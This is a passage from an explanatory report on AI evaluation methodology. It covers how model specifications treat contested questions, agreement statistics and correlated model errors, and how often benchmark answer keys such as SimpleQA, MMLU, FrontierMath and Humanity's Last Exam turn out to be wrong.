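The factual rule implies the epistemic criterion. The rule on moral questions implies none of the three criteria, because it treats a question as open based on its subject alone, regardless of the arguments, public opinion or public values. The exception comes closest to the political criterion, since basic rights are the core of what liberal democracies share. OpenAI also wants a plain answer where there is no moral ambiguity or "valid opposing perspective", as when a user asks whether tall people should be allowed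 to play sports. Deciding which perspectives are valid means applying the epistemic criterion to moral questions too.

Another instruction combines a behavioural criterion, acceptance, with an epistemic one, evidential support. When a topic has several perspectives, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". The two criteria usually agree, but they conflict when a popular belief has little evidence behind it, and OpenAI doesn't say how to weigh them. The factual rule suggests that evidence should take priority on questions of fact.

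Hand thinks teachers should shape how pupils think, whereas OpenAI justifies neutrality by saying that an assistant's goal is to "assist humanity, not to shape it". The company accepts that its models may therefore stay neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong. It also regards refusing to discuss a polarising topic as an agenda in itself, so it does not accept silence as a form of neutrality.

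Anthropic relies less on categories. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) asks the company's model, Claude, to present multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. For factual questions, this standard is close to the epistemic criterion if "consensus" means agreement among people who know the evidence, and close to the behavioural one if it means agreement among the public. The version that Anthropic published in January 2026 supports the epistemic reading, because it tells Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning even when official scientific or government bodies disagree.

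"Moral consensus" is harder to interpret. Hardly anyone openly defends slavery, so the rule probably gives the same result there as OpenAI's exception. But attitudes to gay relationships differ widely between countries, so whether a consensus exists depends on whose views count. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, though they acknowledge that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate. They also say that by good values they do not mean a fixed set of "correct" ones. An evaluator who wants to test Claude against the constitution on a moral question therefore has to supply much of the standard themselves.

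*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a rule that rests more openly on what people think. As many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should approve of the answer, and the approval rate should be the same on each side. People can approve of an answer because it represents their perspective fairly, without agreeing with its conclusion. The rule suits euthanasia. On the cause of global warming, however, people who deny a human role might withhold approval until the answer treated their view as a serious rival, and equal approval would then require false balance. The rule therefore needs a separate criterion for which topics it should cover.

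OpenAI has revised its document twice since the summer of 2026. In August it clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). On 29 October it reorganised the whole text around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, but kept the objectivity default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear. A user who sounds sceptical about warming should thus get the same account of its cause as anyone else. The 2025 version already implied this, since only an explicit instruction could override the default.

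*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Its main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. The 2025 examples of a flat Earth, slavery and tall athletes have the same weakness, because all three criteria give an acceptable answer or none. An example about paracetamol and autism would be a harder test.

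## Does agreement among people or models show that a question is settled?

Agreement is a sign that a question is settled, but raters sometimes agree by chance or because they made the same mistake. Statistics can correct for chance agreement. A shared mistake is harder to detect, because the raters' labels match whether they are correct or not.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each decide whether 100 remarks are acceptable, and their answers match on 90. This looks like strong agreement, but each rater said "yes" to 90 remarks. If they had answered at random, each still saying "yes" nine times in ten, they would have matched on

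$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

of the remarks. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each rater had said "yes" to only 50 remarks, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same 90 matches would have given a kappa of 0.80.

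The counts explain the low kappa. Both raters accepted 85 remarks, both rejected 5, and they split on the other 10. Of the 15 remarks that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only 5, which is poor agreement if the purpose is to find unacceptable remarks. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls it a paradox that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is very common. An evaluator can avoid confusion by publishing the counts next to the kappa.

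Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have labelled the same items. *Krippendorff's alpha* does a similar job for larger and messier sets of labels. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, as Hughes (2021) notes in *krippendorffsalpha*, and it can treat some disagreements as larger than others. On a five-point scale, for example, 4 against 5 can count for less than 1 against 5. Social scientists commonly rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8.

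Neither statistic compares the labels with the ground truth. Two doctors sorting ulcer patients by cause in 1980 could have reached a high kappa while wrongly blaming acid and stress. Low agreement can also mislead, because raters may be answering different questions. If the instructions don't say whether "offensive" means offensive to the rater or to the people the remark is about, some raters will judge one and some the other. If nearly everyone would agree on the answer to each question, clearer instructions would raise agreement without changing anyone's mind.

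### How many votes a panel is worth

The case for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who showed in 1785 that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently. Three raters who are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question will have a correct majority with probability

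$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784,$$

and nine will have one about 90% of the time. But if all nine learned from the same textbook and always make the same mistakes, their majority is right 70% of the time, like any one of them.

Real panels fall somewhere in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated where with a formula from survey sampling. If $k$ raters have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth about

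$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Kohli gave 1,000 natural language inference items to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human labels. The errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$ votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

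The nine models all gave the same answer on 319 items, but that answer differed from the human majority's on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on only about 0.02%. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%.

"Wrong" here means only that most people disagreed with the answer, and people were divided on some of these items. But the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a different test with fixed correct answers. Groups of ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, though that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it ignores any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

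Choosing models from different developers is an obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. The three pairs with the most similar errors in Kohli's panel all came from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lowering the correlation may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

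$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%, and the maximum is 5%, when the other model also makes every error the better model makes. The 0.5% is the product of the two error rates, so it rises if the second model is replaced with a less accurate one. The replacement can therefore increase shared errors even if its errors are less correlated with the first model's.

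Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second reading method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Better models may not fix this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models and found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. A model that grades others without a trusted answer key will therefore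 accept many of the mistakes it would have made itself.

Even the correlation between pairs of models can understate how often every model in a group is wrong at once. Chen (2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models were wrong on the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

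### Where models agree on a wrong answer

Developers often treat a model's agreement with itself as a sign of confidence. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested this by having Qwen3-8B, a small model, answer each multiple-choice medical question eight times. The table shows how often all eight answers matched and how often the unanimous answer was wrong.

| Question set | Questions with eight matching answers | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
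|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (medicine) | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

This is closer to asking one doctor the same question eight times than to asking eight doctors. A second model of the same size, trained for medical reasoning, was wrong on only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers, so these error rates depend heavily on the model as well as the questions.

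Larger models can have the same problem. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched, the model was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave matching answers less often but was slightly more accurate overall. These models are well behind today's best, so the error rates are out of date, but the comparison shows that a more consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate.

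Different models can also make the same mistake. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) gave 1,500 four-option questions about images to three small vision-language models (InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano). When two models both disagreed with the answer key, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the answers between questions, the figure fell to 26% to 27%. A tempting wrong option could explain this, but so could an error in the key. The team uses unanimous conflicts with the key only to decide which questions people should check first.

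The best evidence from recent, larger models concerns a task where the correct answer is uncertain. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 why pupils had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from online mathematics tutoring. The choices included a conceptual gap, a procedural slip and "not applicable", which was for excerpts with too little information. Two researchers labelled the same excerpts independently, then settled their 29 disagreements by discussion without seeing the models' answers.

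| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| One model with another | 0.755 to 0.781 |
| Each model with the agreed human labels | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| The two researchers before discussion | 0.588 |

The models tended to diagnose a conceptual gap. In one excerpt, the recording cut out before the pupil finished, so the researchers declined to diagnose, but all three models reported a conceptual gap. The models answered "not applicable" for 9% to 10% of excerpts, compared with 21% in the human labels.

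The models' agreement alone would have made the labels look fairly reliable. But the last row of the table also weakens the case for using the human labels as the standard, since each model agreed with the final human labels about as well as the researchers had first agreed with each other. The models may share a bias, or they may all be following the written instructions while the researchers rely on unwritten conventions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in two different types of automated judge and could not distinguish between these explanations. The excerpt that cut out is stronger evidence of a shared bias, because nobody could have diagnosed the pupil's mistake from it.

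### Where disagreement and agreement are informative

Models with correlated errors can still disagree often. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right, and both are wrong on 15. Independent errors would overlap on only $0.3 \times 0.3 \times 100 = 9$ questions, so these errors are correlated. But each model is also wrong on 15 questions that the other gets right, so they disagree on at least 30 questions.

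*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Models with similar accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models that got more than 60% right, the range was 16% to 38%. The questions have reference answers, so most of this disagreement shows that at least one model was wrong, not that the questions are open.

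The choice of model can change a result. Yang and Wang had eight models score essays from a trial of a literacy programme in American primary schools. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, depending on the model. Every model's scores indicated that the programme worked, but they all gave a smaller benefit than the original human scores, which had put it at 0.44.

Agreement is much better evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must agree, but two that both get a problem wrong on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has a thousand possible answers, will often disagree. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) used agreement between models to choose among 12 solutions that one large model had written for each of 30 problems from that competition. Choosing the most common of the 12 answers was correct on 11 problems.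 Choosing the answer favoured by a panel of four models from different developers was correct on 17, the most possible with those solutions.

Liu also measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer. They never did on 60 problems from two years of the competition, but they did on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of MMLU-Pro questions. Liu attributes the last figure to MMLU-Pro's ten-option format. That can't be the whole explanation, because the science questions have only four options, so models should choose the same wrong answer by chance more often. Shared misconceptions or mistakes in the answer key may also contribute.

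### The counter-evidence test

Agreement that rests on good reasons should survive a challenge better than agreement that rests on a shared mistake. Wang and colleagues built a test on this idea. For each unanimous medical answer, the model wrote search queries meant to support the other options. A search system retrieved medical documents for those queries, and the model answered eight more times with the documents provided. The researchers instructed it to consider the opposing case but did not require it to change its answer. They counted the consensus as "flipped" if the original answer no longer had a majority.

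With Qwen3-8B, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong consensus answers flipped on the first three question sets in the table, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. The documents seem to have caused the difference. On MedQA, the instruction alone flipped none of the 746 unanimous answers, and irrelevant documents flipped only 1.0% of the wrong ones.

The test separates right answers from wrong ones only weakly. In every set, at least 73% of wrong answers passed it. Wang and colleagues also scored each answer by how many of the eight new replies kept it. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong consensus answer, the correct one scores higher about 64% to 73% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance.

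On MedQA, 646 of the unanimous answers were right and 100 were wrong. A version of the test with a neutral instruction flipped about 23 of the right answers (3.6%) and 12 of the wrong ones. Discarding every flipped answer would remove about two correct answers for each wrong one, and would lower the error rate among the rest only from 13.4% to 12.4%.

Wang and colleagues did better by combining the score with a check on whether the model's eight explanations supported one another, and by using questions with known answers to set the cut-off. The system then answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, with an error rate of 9.0%.

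The result also depends on how easily a model changes its answers. Llama-3.1-8B flipped on 54.2% of wrong answers in one set, but it also flipped on up to 28.3% of correct ones. All three models in the study were small and all the questions were multiple choice, so the results may not carry over to larger models or open-ended answers. The quality of the documents also affects the test. Almost any settled claim has some text against it, such as tobacco advertisements that dispute the link with cancer, so a flip is a reason to recheck the evidence but does not show that the question is open.

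### A procedure for testing agreement

An evaluator can learn more by changing the conditions and seeing whether the disagreement shrinks than by calculating one kappa.

1. Repeat the labelling. Ask the same people again a few weeks later, and run each model again with the options in a different order. If raters contradict their own earlier answers, some of the disagreement is noise. Where raters split, clarify the instructions and try them on new items. Cohn and colleagues went through about ten rounds of this on 330 excerpts that they kept out of the final test.
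2. Vary the raters. Include people with different training as well as models from different developers. On some items with known answers, count how often the raters are wrong together, and use the result to estimate how many independent votes they are worth.
3. Supply evidence. Give all the raters the same relevant facts and the best case against the majority view, then have them answer again separately.

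Gorbett and colleagues offer another way to check models without an answer key. The evaluator asks separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models accept both claims, they share an error. But models that reject the true claim and accept the false one are still consistent, so passing the check doesn't show that they are right.

If two dermatologists disagree about a photograph but agree once they see a biopsy, the question had an answer that the photograph did not show. If people still disagree over whether a remark is offensive after reading the same context and clear instructions, they probably differ in judgement, and collecting more labels will measure the split but not remove it. If raters agree throughout, the evaluator still has to check a sample of their answers against something other than their opinions, such as a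 measurement or a proof.

Raters should give their new answers before they see anyone else's, because disagreement can also shrink when people or models conform. In Wang and colleagues' study, when the model's first eight answers to a question did not all match, the system showed it its earlier answers along with new documents and told it to answer with less uncertainty. Of the MedQA answers that became unanimous only in the fourth round, 58.2% were wrong. Those questions were probably harder, but an evaluator who saw only the final votes could not have distinguished them from questions on which all eight answers matched immediately.

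## How are answer keys for settled questions built, and how often are they wrong?

Benchmark makers can check the answer to a settled question against a source, a calculation or an expert's reasoning, and most do. Reviews have still found faults in anywhere from about 3% to 42% of a benchmark's questions, depending on how the makers chose the questions and how carefully they checked the answers.

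### SimpleQA: two people and two websites

OpenAI designed SimpleQA, its benchmark of short factual questions, so that nobody could reasonably dispute the answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human annotators produced the benchmark's 4,326 questions.

1. A trainer writes a question with a single answer that will not change, and links to a web page that supports it. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so the trainer has to ask which city or which company. A question about a character's partner in a television series has to name the season.
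2. The trainer marks four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and keeps the question only if at least one reply is wrong.
3. Automated classifiers look for broken rules, such as a missing unit, and send faulty questions back for revision.
4. A second trainer answers the question without seeing the first answer, and says whether it has one indisputable answer that will stay the same. OpenAI drops the question if the two answers differ, if the second trainer objects, or if all the supporting pages come from one website.

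OpenAI estimated how many errors remained by having a third trainer answer 1,000 of the finished questions. The grader accepted 944 of the answers, and Wei and colleagues checked the other 56 by hand. The grader had wrongly rejected 15 of them. The third trainer had answered 7 questions incompletely and contradicted their own source on 6. The remaining 28 questions, or 2.8% of the sample, were faulty. One did not say whether it meant driving or flying distance. On another, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

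Wei and colleagues therefore put the error rate at around 3%. With a sample of 1,000, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 4% by chance alone. A bigger problem is that this check finds an error only when the third trainer disagrees with the key. If all three trainers read the same mistaken page, their answers match and the check misses the error. This could easily happen because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, so the true error rate is probably above 3%.

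### The repairs in SimpleQA Verified

A team at Google later cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions, as Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, explain.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
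| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models answered correctly | 1,000 |

Only one of these steps dealt with wrong answers. In it, Haas and colleagues compared the original source pages with the answers of several models that could search the web. They corrected what they could, then removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and 44 numerical questions on which the sources and the key differed by more than 5%. These were 12% of the 1,218 questions they examined, four times OpenAI's estimate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Haas and colleagues had favoured difficult questions in the earlier steps, and a conflict between sources doesn't prove that the key is wrong.

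They also replaced many exact numbers with ranges. The original grader had to check numbers to the last significant figure. When the key gave 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the grader rejected 8,333. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts still need an exact match, medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1%, and very large ones get about 5%. This change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Some of the ranges look too wide. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the key accepts any figure between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157.

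The scores are now out of date. The best model that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 42.7% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified with 55.6, on a measure that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. Haas and colleagues got nearly perfect results when they let models search the web, so the benchmark is useful only for testing what a model can recall.

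### GPQA: expert writing and validation

*GPQA* (2023), by David Rein and colleagues, introduced a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The name stands for "Google-proof" questions and answers at graduate level. The questions are designed so that nobody can check them by finding a web page with the answer.

Someone who has a PhD in the field, or is studying for one, writes the question and explains the answer. Another expert in the same field answers it and criticises it, and the writer revises it. A third expert then answers the revised version. Finally, three experts in other fields try the question with unrestricted web access, spending over half an hour on each question on average. Writers earn bonuses when the experts agree with their answer and when the non-experts get it wrong, which gives them a reason to write questions that are both sound and difficult.

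The experts agreed with the key 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%. The experts' agreement rises to 74% if we leave out answers they recognised as clear mistakes after reading the question writer's explanation. The other 26% could be wrong keys or mistakes the experts did not recognise. Rein and colleagues also made a stricter subset, GPQA Diamond, of 198 questions on which the expert checks supported the key and most non-experts had failed.

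When non-experts fail a question, that shows the question is hard but not that its key is right, because people also "fail" a question whose key is wrong. The evidence for each key is the writer's explanation and the agreement of one or two other specialists. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark appeared. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro among the firm's legacy evaluations.

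### Early estimates of the error rate were too low

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free websites. An early commenter on the forum post *Broken Benchmark MMLU* guessed that 1% to 2% of the labels were wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) re-examined 5,700 of the questions and estimated that 6.49% contained errors. The errors were unevenly spread across subjects and affected 57% of the virology questions in the sample. Some questions were ambiguous, and some answers had been copied incorrectly. For example, the original source gave B and the MMLU key gave C.

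The error estimates for FrontierMath rose much further. The research group Epoch AI runs this benchmark of 350 original mathematics problems, which professional mathematicians wrote and vetted. Each can take a specialist several hours or even days. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* still estimated the error rate at 7%. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People checked the flags, and on 12 June Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 removals, which left 338 problems.

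Scores rose on the corrected version, but the ranking of models stayed much the same, according to a blog post by the vendor Digital Applied (2026). On Tier 4, the hardest part, GPT-5.5 rose from roughly 35% to about 72.5%. Digital Applied concludes that the errors had mostly caused correct answers to lose marks.

That is probably right, but new answer keys may not explain the whole rise. GPT-5.5's score of 35% on the 48 private Tier 4 problems means it had solved about 17. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which left 41 private ones. If GPT-5.5 kept all 17 and also solved the 12 corrected problems, it would score 29 out of 41, or 71%. So either it solved nearly all the corrected problems, or it also gained from being run again.

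### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong keys

FrontierMath's error rate was several times higher than MMLU's, even though its problem writers were better qualified than the students who compiled MMLU. One reason is that long, original problems are hard to check without something like a machine-checked proof. Another is that many makers of difficult benchmarks discard the questions that models can already answer.

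Suppose a team drafts 1,000 questions, of which 30 have a wrong key, and tests them on a model that answers 90% of the sound questions correctly. The team keeps only the questions on which the model's answer differs from the key. That leaves 97 of the 970 sound questions. The model's answers will usually differ from the wrong keys as well, whether or not the model is right, so up to 30 of those questions survive. The share of wrong keys has risen from 3% to

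$$\frac{30}{97 + 30} \approx 24\%.$$

If the model answers 99% of the sound questions correctly, only about 10 of them pass the filter along with the 30 bad ones, so three quarters of the finished benchmark is wrong. A filter that worked well with weak models therefore needs much better checking with strong ones.

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from specialists in many fields, used a filter of this kind. Its organisers rejected any question that leading models could answer and sent the rest through two stages of expert review. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicted the answers to 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It partly blamed the review guidelines, which did not require reviewers to verify an explanation if this would take more than five minutes.

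One of the disputed questions asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, which decay within milliseconds, and theory suggests that a larger amount would not be a gas. Someone could defend the key because oganesson is in the same column of the periodic table as the noble gases. The question was meant to be settled, but its answer depends on whether "noble gas" means any element in that column or only those that are gases.

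The organisers had experts review the biology, chemistry and health questions again, and reported that the experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of them. This is well below 29%, but both figures are high for a test whose answers are supposed to be unambiguous. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

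*From Small to Large* (November 2026), a medical audit, shows how strongly wrong keys are concentrated among the questions that models miss. It tested twelve models, then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judge 612 of the keys. Claude saw the question, the options and the key, but not the models' answers, and chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every flagged key, and the flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

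| Questions | Keys audited | Flags that stood | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All twelve models solved (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0% |

The flags cover plain mistakes, outdated or ambiguous questions, and questions with equally good alternative answers. The audit's weakness is that it relied on models throughout. Wang and colleagues found that small models often agree on wrong medical answers, so an auditing model might have rejected a correct key because it made the same mistake as the models under test, or approved a wrong key among the 60 questions that every model "solved". The researchers have released the flagged questions for clinicians to check.

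### Using models to find errors in the key

Having experts recheck every question is too expensive, so auditors need a way to decide which questions to check first. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried one in a preprint of 1 December 2026, described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions and picked out the 69 on which all twelve gave the same answer and that answer differed from the key.

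The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer. Even if the key were right in all six unresolved cases, 91% of the flags would have been justified.

In one case, the question is what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. The correct answer, which the models gave, is that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as the import subtracts from net exports.

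The method missed most of the known errors. The questions included 85 whose keys the earlier review had corrected, and every model's answer differed from the wrong key on only 34 of them. The other 51 (60%) would have gone unnoticed, because the method does not flag a question if even one model's answer matches the key.

A technique that biologists use to count animals gives a rough idea of how many wrong keys there were in all. If two searches are independent, the share of one search's finds that the other also made estimates how thorough the other was. The expert review had already found 34 of the 63 errors that the models exposed, or 54%. If its 85 corrections were 54% of the total, there were about

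$$\frac{85 \times 63}{34} \approx 158$$

wrong keys, or 2.9% of the questions. This assumes that the experts had looked at all 5,406 questions. It is also likely to be an underestimate, because an obvious error is easier for both people and models to find. The figure is lower than 6.49% partly because it counts only wrong keys, and not ambiguous or otherwise faulty questions.

When an answer key records a preference, unanimous disagreement among models is weaker evidence that the key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found 27 questions, each asking which of two replies was better, on which every ordinary language model in its panel rejected the reference answer. In some cases the label was wrong. In others, both replies solved a mathematics problem correctly and differed only in presentation, such as whether the answer appeared in a box, and the models chose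 the tidier one. Which reply was better in those cases was a matter of judgement, but the test scored it as a settled question.

Auditors can check more questions for wrong keys if they don't require every model to disagree with the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) manually checked every statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among 25 multiple-choice questions from a high-school exam and none in two other exams. Most of the other missed questions were hard, or needed an image or an earlier question that the models had not seen.

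The statistical flags in Truong's work instead compare models' results on each question with their total scores. If a benchmark reports one average score, its questions should all measure roughly the same ability, and models with high totals should do better on each question than models with low totals. When weak models get a question "right" and strong ones get it "wrong", the key may contain a common mistake that only the weak models still make.

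That approach needs results from many models, and it can't flag a question that they all get wrong, because strong and weak models then score the same. The 27 unanimously rejected items dropped out of the item-response analysis for this reason, so the researchers inspected them by hand. Yue and Vance's signal picks up exactly this kind of question. Neither approach finds a wrong key if every model's answer matches it.

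### Errors by the grader

A correct answer can also be marked wrong when the key is right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-grade apparent model errors on physics benchmarks and sort them by cause. A *model error*, the only kind that reflects the model's ability, is a wrong answer to a sound question. A *grader error* is a correct answer that the grader rejects, often because it is in an equivalent mathematical form or follows a different convention. A *benchmark error* is a fault in the question or the reference solution, including any missing assumption that a reader could not infer from the text.

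Graders can account for a large share of the errors. Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics problems, has its own model grader, Omni-Judge. To produce a revised version, Omni-MATH-2, researchers checked every problem by hand, supplied missing figures and information, and separated 4,181 problems with an exact answer from 247 that called for a proof, an estimate or an image. They then compared Omni-Judge's marks with those of GPT-5 mini. According to *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026), Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements that an expert resolved. With such a grader, scores can stop rising while models are still improving, and correcting the answer key would not help.

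### What wrong keys do to a score

Let $e$ be the share of questions with a wrong key, $a$ a model's accuracy on the sound questions, and $m$ the share of wrong keys that its answers happen to match. Its score is then

$$a(1 - e) + me.$$

A perfect model has $a = 1$ and $m = 0$. If 6% of the keys are wrong, it scores 94%, and only a model that gives some of the key's wrong answers can score higher. A score of 96% would mean the model had matched at least a third of the wrong keys, perhaps because it reproduces the authors' misconceptions or because its training data included the answer key.

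Leading models are often closer together than six points. On the Artificial Analysis index of October 2026, which combines several benchmarks, the top two models scored 58 and 57. The wrong keys cannot reorder two models if neither matches any of them, because both lose the same share of their points. The danger comes from differences in $m$. Suppose model A is right on 97% of the sound questions and matches no wrong keys, while model B is right on 96% but has memorised a quarter of the wrong ones. With 6% of keys wrong, A scores

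$$0.97 \times 94 = 91.2$$

and B scores

$$0.96 \times 94 + 0.25 \times 6 = 91.7,$$

so the worse model comes first.

Recent audits have changed models' scores far more than their rankings. FrontierMath's ranking stayed the same after corrections to more than a third of its problems. Removing the 125 flagged medical questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points, and the only change in order was that DeepSeek V4 Flash moved 0.3 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with which it had been tied. A few wrong answers in the key therefore usually don't affect which of two models ranks higher, unless their scores are close. But they make a model's measured error rate unreliable, because most of the errors recorded for the highest-scoring models may be mistakes in the key.

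### Keys that can be revised

Evaluators need an orderly way to correct errors in the first version of a key. Researchers at Amazon propose one in *DeepFact* (2026), for a benchmark that tests AI fact-checkers on claims from long, AI-written research reports. Experts with PhD-level training who worked without help correctly labelled only 60.8% of the claims in a hidden set with known answers.

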